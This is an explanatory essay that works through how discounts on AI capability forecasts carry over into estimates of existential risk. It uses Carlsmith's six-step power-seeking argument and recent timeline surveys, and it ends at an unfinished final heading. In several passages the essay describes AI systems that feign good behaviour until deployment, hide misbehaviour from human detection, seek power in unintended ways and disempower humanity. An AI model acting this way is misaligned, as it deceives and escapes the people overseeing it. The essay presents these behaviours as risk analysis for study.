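# How a discount on AI capability forecasts changes estimates of AI risk

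## What a capability discount is and how risk estimates are built from steps

Estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) rest partly on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Many people think those forecasts are inflated, and some conclude that if the forecasts are too high by a third, estimates of AI risk are too high by a third as well. Doubts about the technology and doubts about the danger often appear together. An essay in Scientific American, for instance, urged the public and regulators to look to scholars who have pushed back on AI hype, and in the same passage dismissed AI companies' talk of "existential risk" as fearmongering about imaginary scenarios. In this literature, an existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent loss. Once someone puts numbers on both the forecast and the risk,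 anyone can use arithmetic to check the step from one to the other.

### Forecasts, discounts and conditional probabilities

A capability forecast gives the probability that AI will reach a defined level of ability, called the milestone, by a stated date. Small differences in the milestone can change that probability a great deal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) cited a 2017 survey that asked AI experts whether machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Their median probability was more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording of the question. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, their answers were 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought these answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight.

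A capability discount is a downward adjustment to such a forecast, either to what AI will be able to do or to when it will be able to do it. Someone who hears a 60% forecast and believes 40% has discounted it by a third. But "inflated by a third" could equally mean that progress will be a third slower than forecast or that the systems will be a third less capable, and neither is a claim about probability.

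A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, worked through a small case. Someone puts 80% on GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical future language model, turning out "scary smart". If it does, this person puts 50% on an existential catastrophe from AI, and if it does not, 10%. The overall probability weights each conditional figure by the chance that its condition holds:

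0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42%.

The 50% applies only if the scary-smart model exists. A person who comes to doubt that it will ever exist can lower the 80% and still have no reason to change the 50%.

A decomposition extends this arithmetic to a catastrophe that takes several steps. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole chain. The steps do not have to be independent, since each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith preferred numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive. Two people who have each put a number on every step can see which steps they disagree about.

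### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe by 2070

The milestone in Carlsmith's argument is the APS system, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The definition has three parts:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
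- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions. Several smaller systems working together can qualify. Carlsmith set the bar below "human-level AI" and well below superintelligence. He wanted a level that AI would need to reach to be dangerous, and he accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening. So someone who is quite sure that superintelligence will never exist can still accept a forecast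 of APS systems.

The argument has six steps, each with the probability that Carlsmith gave it in April 2021.

| Step | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
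| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
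| 6. Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%, is his estimate of the probability that existential catastrophe happens this way by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every step.

He spent little time defending the 65% for timelines, which was his own forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy. He invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own number or even a different milestone. He based the 80% for incentives on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do that work without together forming an APS system.

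He was torn about how hard alignment would be. Developers select systems by their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the objectives inside them, so they cannot easily guarantee that those objectives are good. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, ordinary testing should expose many faults, and a system that successfully feigns good behaviour until its release is a fairly specific case. He therefore put the probability that alignment would prove hard at 40%. If it does, and the incentives to build are strong, he put the probability of serious failures at 65%. He left 35% for avoiding them because society may respond to smaller accidents, the misaligned systems may be limited in what they can do, and companies and governments have a strong interest in preventing trillion-dollar losses.

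A trillion dollars in damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that failures on the first scale would grow to the second. He had thought least about the last step, where his 95% allows a small chance that a future run by such systems would not be so bad.

The six steps fall under three broader questions. The first is whether the system arrives, which depends on timelines and incentives, together 52%. The second is whether it is misaligned, so that it seeks power its designers never meant it to have. This depends on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, together 26%. The third is whether correction fails, which covers disempowerment and catastrophe, together 38%. These groups overlap somewhat, since the figure for high-impact failures already allows for some correction after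 early accidents. Only the 65% at the top of the table comes from a forecast of AI capability. The five figures below it are judgements about economics, engineering and politics in a world where APS systems are already feasible.

Those five figures multiply to 7.9%, which is the conditional risk, or the probability of catastrophe given that AI reaches the milestone. Carlsmith soon decided that this was too low. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that a total of 5% with 65% on timelines committed him to being about 92% confident of survival once such systems could be built, and he did not expect to feel nearly that confident when he encountered them. In a talk in March 2022, he said that he had raised his numbers, "especially for premises two through five", and was now above 10% overall, though he had not settled on new estimates. A note he added to the report in May 2022 also gives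 the total as more than 10%, without new figures for the separate steps. The 2021 numbers are therefore a worked example and not a current estimate. If timelines stayed at 65%, the new total implies a conditional risk above 15%, about twice the old one. By Carlsmith's account, most of the increase came from steps other than the capability forecast.

### How far to trust a chain of probabilities

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also listed ways the method can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case each extra step lowers the total. And catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps is false, so the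 product is a lower bound.

In his review of the report, Eli Lifland emphasized the concern about downward bias and suggested estimating how likely the world is to reach a good outcome instead. Carlsmith replied that this question is too broad because it includes the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. He argued in the report that forecasting the conclusion directly doesn't solve the problem either, because it hides how many things all have to go wrong.

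As a partial check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, which again multiply to about 5%. The probability for alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 35% because the shorter argument no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. Each probability in a decomposition therefore depends on the assumptions made in earlier steps and can't be reused under different ones.

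The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a broader objection. If that objection is right, it applies equally to the 5% and to a corrected figure a third lower, since any flaw in the original carries over to the correction. The list of steps would still separate the claims that depend on how capable AI becomes from those that do not.

### When a discount carries over to the risk in full

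Write p for the probability of the first step and c for the conditional risk, the product of the other five. The estimate is then p × c. A discount changes p to some new value p′ and may also change c to c′, and the new estimate stands to the old one in the ratio

(p′ ÷ p) × (c′ ÷ c).

The simple inference, that the risk falls by a third, is correct when p falls by exactly a third and c does not change. The timelines estimate then drops from 65% to 43%, the other five figures stay the same, and the total falls from 5.1% to 3.4%. Otherwise, the inference is correct only if two errors happen to cancel.

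A discount on the speed of AI progress need not lower p in proportion. Take a forecaster in 2021 who put p at 65% and thought that if APS systems came by 2070 at all, they would come by 2045. Suppose she now decides that progress will run at two thirds of the speed she had assumed. The 24 years become 36, and the latest of those arrival dates moves to 2057. All of the arrival dates are still before 2070, so her 65% stands and, if the later steps do not change, so does her 5%. If she had instead placed most of that 65% in the 2060s, the same slowdown would have cut it by far more than a third. A sceptic who doubts only superintelligence, a milestone well above the APS system, may have no reason to change p at all.

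It is just as easy to forget c. Carlsmith pointed out that outperforming the best individual workers is a long way from outperforming the best human organisations with the best available technology. Someone who thinks AI will get only just past the first threshold might therefore cut both the timelines and disempowerment figures by a third, lowering the total to 2.3%, less than half of where it started. Estimates for the later steps can also rise. Carlsmith argued that a very rapid rise in capability leaves people less time to learn from failures and correct them. A sceptic who expects decades of stagnation and then a sudden breakthrough would have grounds to raise the disempowerment figure, and raising it from 40% to 60% would cancel the timelines discount.

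For the overall risk to fall by the same fraction as the milestone's probability, all of the risk must also depend on reaching the milestone. This condition is easy to miss when the estimate is a chain of steps. In the GPT-6 example, the person still sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if GPT-6 disappoints, so cutting the 80% by a third, to 53%, lowers the overall risk by only about a quarter, from 42% to 31%. Carlsmith's six steps leave out no such remaining risk only because he was counting one kind of catastrophe, in which every step comes true.

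His figures also apply only to the period up to 2070, as he stressed, and a later end date would raise them. A discount that only delays the milestone leaves the chance of ever reaching it unchanged, but it can lower the probability of catastrophe by 2070 by pushing some of the danger past that year. A discount can also assume a ceiling, a level of capability that AI does not pass. This raises the chance that AI never reaches the milestone, so a later end date does not restore the probability that the ceiling removes from the first step.

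## Stating the discount as a change in the forecast

A person can call an AI forecast hype without saying which number in it is too high. A forecast that AI will reach some milestone by 2050 combines a judgement about whether AI will ever reach it with a judgement about when, and a sceptic can doubt either one alone. Other sceptics accept both judgements but doubt that high test scores mean much, or that people will start using the systems quickly. Some of these doubts change different parts of the forecast, while others leave it unchanged.

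### Whether the milestone arrives, and when

Let c be the probability that AI ever reaches the milestone, and let G(t) be the probability that it does so by year t, supposing that it does so at all. The probability that AI reaches the milestone by year t is then

F(t) = c × G(t).

Over time, G rises from 0 to 1, so F rises from 0 to c. The chance that the milestone never arrives is 1 − c. A delay moves the dates in G later without changing c, while a ceiling discount lowers c. If a forecaster comes to see a 30% chance that AI will permanently stall below the milestone, for a reason she had not already counted, she multiplies her c by 0.7.

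Carlsmith's 65% estimate for timelines is F(2070). He did not split it into c and G, so we cannot tell from the figure alone how much a delay would lower it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"), asks about the two parts separately. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the experts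 gave a 25% probability that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

With c = 80%, the experts' forecast is roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Anyone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 has left out c. If G rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall probability reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058.

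These products are approximate, because multiplying two group medians does not give the median of the individual products. The 80% also covers only the period up to 2100, and the event being forecast is the panel's agreement that AGI exists, which could come some time after AGI itself. These figures can't be used directly in Carlsmith's first step, because an APS system has to beat the best humans only at some powerful set of tasks, while the panel's AGI has to beat very good professionals at nearly everything done at a desk.

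Suppose two sceptics think the 40% for 2050 is twice as high as it should be. One expects everything to happen eleven years later than the panel does, so the 25% the experts gave for 2039 now applies to 2050. The other keeps the panel's dates but halves c. If we treat the 80% as the chance that AGI ever arrives, their forecasts are as follows.

| Probability of AGI | Panel | Eleven-year delay | c halved |
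|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| By 2065 | 60% | about 45% | 30% |
| Ever | 80% | 80% | 40% |

(The 45% again assumes that G rises evenly between the panel's dates.) The two sceptics give the same probability of AGI by 2050, but one gives twice the other's probability that AGI will ever exist. Someone who knows only that both "discounted the forecast by half" cannot work out what either should think about 2065, or about the danger, which the extra years may change.

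### Turning a slower pace into dates

Many doubters accept that AI is progressing, but more slowly than enthusiasts claim. A well-documented discount of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, which graded its own forecast. *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario it published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, which is 1 if the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast, and puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

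To turn a pace r into a date, take the time between the forecast and the predicted event, divide it by r, and count forward again from the date of the forecast:

t′ = t₀ + (t − t₀) ÷ r.

For *AI 2027*, t₀ is 2025.25. The start of 2027 is 1.75 years later, and dividing by 0.65 stretches that to 2.7 years, which moves the date to late 2027. The end of 2027 is 2.75 years after t₀ and moves to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gave these dates for a constant 65% pace. But its forecasters did not expect the pace to stay constant, because they thought growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers would slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

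A discount of about a third on speed therefore delayed the nearer milestone by less than a year, but the same discount delays a distant milestone far more. If progress from the spring of 2026 runs at 65% of the forecast pace, the expert panel's conditional median moves from 2050 to around 2063. A pace discount stretches G, so later dates move further, and it leaves c unchanged.

The single figure also combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. Averages across categories of prediction ran from 58% to 66%, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, largely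 because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

The 65% figure is also not a discount on what the forecasters themselves believed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explained that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The scenario was one detailed path that its authors considered plausible, and they disagreed about dates. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the mid-2028 date that the adjusted 65% pace implied.

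By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. Its forecasters calculated that coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. Part of the rise may come from the forecasters dropping some old predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed the discount on one important measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, they wrote, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably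 arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still put the probability of that outcome at somewhat under 50%. The five-month lead concerns how much AI accelerates research at one company, so it does not replace the 75% as a grade for the whole scenario. But it undermines the conversion from pace to date, which works only while the ratio between actual and predicted speed stays roughly constant.

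### Lower reliability and slower adoption

A sceptic may accept every forecast of test scores and still expect powerful AI much later, because they think the scores overstate how reliable or useful a system is at real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that long timelines can come from thinking that benchmarks are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is, as well as from expecting slower gains on benchmarks.

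This reliability discount raises the score that AI needs before it counts as having reached the milestone. The resulting delay depends on how fast the scores are rising. A simple model from the AI Futures Project illustrates this. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A sceptic who thinks that an uplift of 40 is necessary would lengthen the forecast by only about five months. With the threshold still at 20, a sceptic who thinks that the present uplift is just 1.04,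 which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would forecast 44 months.

On exponential trends, even a large discount on the score can mean only a modest delay, unless no score is high enough to indicate full coding automation. One reader of the August update objected that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, is not evidence that AI can work without them. The forecasters were similarly unsure whether full coding automation would correspond to any finite value of an older measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Someone convinced that no score is enough can't get an arrival date from the trend, and has to put the doubt into c or into a wider spread of dates in G.

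An adoption discount concerns how fast people will put AI to use once it is capable. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, available as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability. He and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, but that is a separate argument. If the milestone is something AI can do, slower adoption leaves both c and G unchanged. It lowers forecasts of how much jobs, output and institutions will have changed by a given date. The expert panel's definition of AGI falls partly between capability and adoption, since it requires the system to be commercially available and limits its cost but does not require that anyone buy it.

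In 2025, results on software benchmarks fell short of the *AI 2027* forecast, while revenue, a rough indicator of adoption, kept up with it. This differs from the usual picture, in which capability advances faster than adoption.

### Where current sceptics place their doubts

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam disputes forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors ever faster until their abilities surge within months or even days. He calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His doubt lowers the probability of the earliest dates for superintelligence in G, but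 does not lower c. In his introduction to the essay, the economics writer Noah Smith went further and predicted that AI in 2040 would "look godlike" with or without an explosion. On Smith's view, rejecting the explosion could cut the forecast for 2027 to almost nothing and barely change the one for 2040.

Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion in November, sets out the other evidence on Naam's side. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating, but that argument is weaker now that METR's report on Anthropic offers one. A doubling of speed is still compatible with his main claim, because feedback can make research faster without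 being strong enough to sustain itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same distinction, and counts cases where the gains soon fizzle out as self-improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord also argues from costs in his essays on AI and computing power. He says that much recent improvement came from increases in computation that will be hard to repeat. This is a reason to expect slower progress, and so a later G. It would lower c only with a further argument that no other source of progress could replace those increases.

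Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. This is a ceiling discount on one method only. He thinks machines can eventually reach human level, and he favours a different kind of system, which would learn a model of how the world behaves. Since c covers arrival by any method, a reader who accepts all of this should leave c high and move G later by however long the replacement takes to develop.

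The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harder to place, because a prediction about a single near date does not separate c from G. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks came from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Someone who expects AI to solve the remaining tasks in 2030 could make the same prediction, as could someone who expects AI never to solve them. Marcus's long-running criticism that language models make elementary errors is closer to a reliability discount, and turning it into a forecast would also require estimating how fast the errors are disappearing.

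A forecast that proves too optimistic leaves the same uncertainty. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, says an AI solved one in 2026. If he is right, the forecast was about a year too early, and anyone who took the miss as evidence of a limit on AI capability was mistaken.

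### Mistakes in applying the discount

Forecasters often correct their own models for overconfidence before they publish, so a reader who then takes off a further third corrects twice for the same fault. In August, the AI Futures Project's updated model gave a 70% probability of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought this too confident and published 60% and 80% as his own view. Lifland also lengthened the model's timelines to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. His own median was 2030, which by August he thought looked closer to the truth.

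Anyone discounting such a forecast should either start from the model's output or have a reason that the forecaster did not already count, such as political intervention. The August figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to slow it down can lower the figures without double-counting.

Another mistake is to take a discount that fits a company's promises and apply it to other people's measurements. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned that prediction into a testable claim and gave it a probability of about 6%. This is a severe discount on the company's claim, but it gives no reason to divide an outside evaluator's benchmark result by the same factor.

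Some evidence falls between promotion and independent measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main trend also relies on Anthropic's own capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on that index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it should be discounted much more than the trend in test scores. METR's tests of public models don't rely on confidential data, but Kinniment, Shetty and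 colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Even an inflated series can give an accurate growth rate. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus one) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The AI Futures Project thought the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but pointed out that the bias would have to be growing to explain the rise. If employees always report twice the true gain, the true gain rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still a twelvefold increase. However, the surveys sampled different groups of staff, so the bias may not have been constant.

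The correction can also be upward. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition programming problems, suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon also look too low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a time-horizon forecast from mid-January that already looked too conservative by early March.

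Caution can make a forecast wrong. Ajeya Cotra's influential model of AI timelines used a rounded-down estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She assumed about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%, according to a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

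The record doesn't support a standard upward correction either. The AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines over 2025 and then shortened them again, with Kokotajlo's median for coding automation moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters surveyed about 2025 predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. Their forecast of the leading AI companies' combined revenue was too low by a factor of about two. Cutting all of their forecasts by a third would have turned a modest overestimate of the benchmark score into a large underestimate and made the revenue forecast worse.

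## Finding the steps that the discount changes

Once a sceptic has stated a discount as later dates, a lower chance of arrival or weaker systems, they can look for every number in the risk estimate that it changes. In Carlsmith's decomposition, only the first of the six steps is a capability forecast, so a discount affects that step directly. It may also affect the other five indirectly. The sceptic can find these effects by checking whether each step's claim itself contains a date or a level of capability, and whether the reasons for its probability depend on when the systems arrive or how capable they are.

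The 2070 deadline applies to all six claims, including the trillion-dollar failures and the disempowerment. If APS systems first become feasible in 2065 instead of 2045, the later steps have five years to happen instead of twenty-five. All six claims also refer to APS systems, which sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum. The reasons behind the probabilities also depend on dates and capability in other ways.

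The later probabilities all assume that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Step 1 already accounts for the chance that they don't, so a sceptic has to answer the second question for a world in which they do, despite her doubts. She needs to ask only whether the systems in that world come later, are weaker or improve more slowly than she assumed before the discount.

### What Carlsmith's reasons depend on

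The 80% for incentives (step 2) rests mainly on the usefulness of AI that can plan. Running a company or a programme of experiments means choosing actions for their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. Carlsmith thought AI that couldn't do this would be severely limited in the work it could do. He gave less weight to the possibilities that training general-purpose agents is the most efficient way to automate tasks with little data, and that sufficiently sophisticated systems learn to plan even if nobody intends it. These reasons don't depend on when AI reaches a given capability, but some depend on how capable it becomes. As AI gets faster and more sophisticated, slow human supervisors hold it back more, and the pressure to remove them grows. A delay therefore doesn't change the 80%, but a ceiling on capability might lower it a little.

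Doubts about AI agents can apply to either of the first two steps. Someone who thinks nobody will get AI to plan reliably over long periods should lower their estimate for step 1, because an APS system has to plan. Someone who thinks planning will be possible, but that companies can get most of what they want without it, should lower their estimate for step 2. Carlsmith took this second doubt seriously. People might have expected writing complex code or playing the video game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that did these things planned at all.

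Alignment difficulty (step 3) depends on both date and capability. Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to learn to control or understand what AI systems are aiming at. A delay therefore seems helpful if the extra years produce research that applies to the systems eventually built. But developers can train larger models without understanding them any better, so progress in building APS systems may be faster than progress in aligning them, however long both take. Timelines also affect how much we can learn about the danger from present-day systems. A sceptic who expects some other method to replace language models should expect today's evidence about alignment, whether reassuring or alarming, to apply less well to later systems.

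Less capable systems are easier to predict and correct. They would also struggle to gain or keep power, which gives them more reason to cooperate with people. Carlsmith's main worry about relying on limited capability was that developers would keep scaling up systems until the safety methods stopped working. A ceiling on capability would remove that worry, so it is a stronger reason than a delay to lower the probability of step 3.

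Some of Carlsmith's optimism about high-impact failures (step 4) came from what he called warning shots, early cases of power-seeking in systems weak enough for people to correct. The time between these warnings and the arrival of highly capable systems matters more than the date of either. A discount that delays both forecasts by ten years leaves people the same time to respond, whereas one that slows the forecast pace of progress gives them more. Even with more time, people may not use it well. Carlsmith pointed out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet climate change was still getting worse more than thirty years later. More capable systems are also better at recognising which misbehaviour people would detect, so the warnings may stop while the underlying problem remains.

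Carlsmith's other reasons for optimism about step 4 are easier to check. Narrow skills or a short planning horizon make large-scale damage less likely, so a ceiling on AI capabilities lowers the probability of this step. Companies and governments have the same interest in preventing such damage whatever the date or the level of AI.

Slower adoption does not affect step 1, but it can affect steps 4 and 5. Carlsmith expected that automated factories, laboratories and weapons would be much easier for misaligned systems to take over than ones that need human workers. If people are slow to automate them, there is less for a misaligned system to seize. But a long delay before APS systems arrive could increase what they can seize, because simpler AI would have more time to automate the economy first.

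The 40% for disempowerment (step 5) depends heavily on how fast capabilities rise once the first APS systems exist. A later arrival date gives no information about that speed. Carlsmith did not assume very rapid gains, but he thought they would turn a short lead over competitors into a larger advantage. Slower gains would leave time for product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He mentioned one precedent, the retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States after well-known accidents.

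It is less obvious how far lower capability reduces the probability of step 5. Whether an AI system can take power depends on its opposition as well as its own abilities, and by then people would probably have AI tools for detecting and resisting misbehaviour. A sceptic who expects the attacking systems to be weaker than forecast should usually expect the same of the defending ones. A general discount on AI capability therefore lowers the probability of step 5 by less than a discount on the attackers alone.

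The discount's effect also depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that they probably don't. He wrote that getting 90% of the way through the reasoning needed to design working nanomachines does not produce machines with 90% of the impact. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then gradually improved. He was more persuaded by Soares's example that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot. If Soares is right, a discount that leaves AI just above the critical level barely changes the risk, while a slightly larger one removes most of it.

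The last step, step 6, is whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. This is mostly a question of values, so Carlsmith's 95% estimate does not depend on the date. If sufficiently intelligent systems converged on good objectives, the probability would depend on capability. Carlsmith doubted that they do, because an AI programmed to lose at chess does not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who believes in convergence should think that a ceiling on capability raises the probability of catastrophe at this step, since it could keep systems below the intelligence at which their objectives would improve.

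### The break-even rule

Indirect effects can strengthen a discount or cancel it. With p again for the probability of step 1, c for the conditional risk, and p′ and c′ for their values after the discount, the total falls only if

c′ ÷ c < p ÷ p′.

Suppose a sceptic cuts step 1 from 65% to 45%. The right-hand side is then 1.44, so the total falls only if the product of the later steps grows by a factor of less than 1.44, from 7.9% to below 11.4%. At 11.4%, the total is back at 5.1%. The later steps must rise more to cancel a bigger cut. They must grow by a factor of 1.11 to cancel a cut of a tenth, and by a factor of 2 to cancel a cut of a half.

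Here is how far each later step would have to rise to cancel the cut on its own.

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Figure that would cancel the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Incentives | 80% | impossible (116%) |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 94% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 58% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | impossible (137%) |

Several small changes can together cancel the cut. Raising the estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 45% each, and for high-impact failures to 75%, is enough. These shifts are small given how unstable the estimates are. Carlsmith reported that his central figure for the total moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

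The probabilities of the later steps can also fall. If the sceptic thinks a later arrival will leave more time for alignment research, and so lowers the probability of the alignment difficulty step from 40% to 35%, the total drops to 3.1%. That is a fall of 39%, compared with 31% from the direct effect alone.

Someone who already thinks the later steps are nearly certain has little room to raise their probabilities. Soares used Carlsmith's shorter, three-step version of the argument and gave the steps about 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. His conditional risk is 90%, so it can't rise by more than a factor of 1.11. If he cut his 85% below 77%, his total would fall whatever happened to the later steps. If the later steps stayed the same, taking 20 percentage points off the first step would take 18 points off Soares's total but only 1.6 off Carlsmith's, so the discount lowers estimates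 most for people who are most pessimistic about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Soares also wrote that most of his hope of survival came from the chance that "we have more time than I expect", and that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. For him, a delay past that date would therefore lower both the probability of the first step and the conditional risk.

### Matching the milestone

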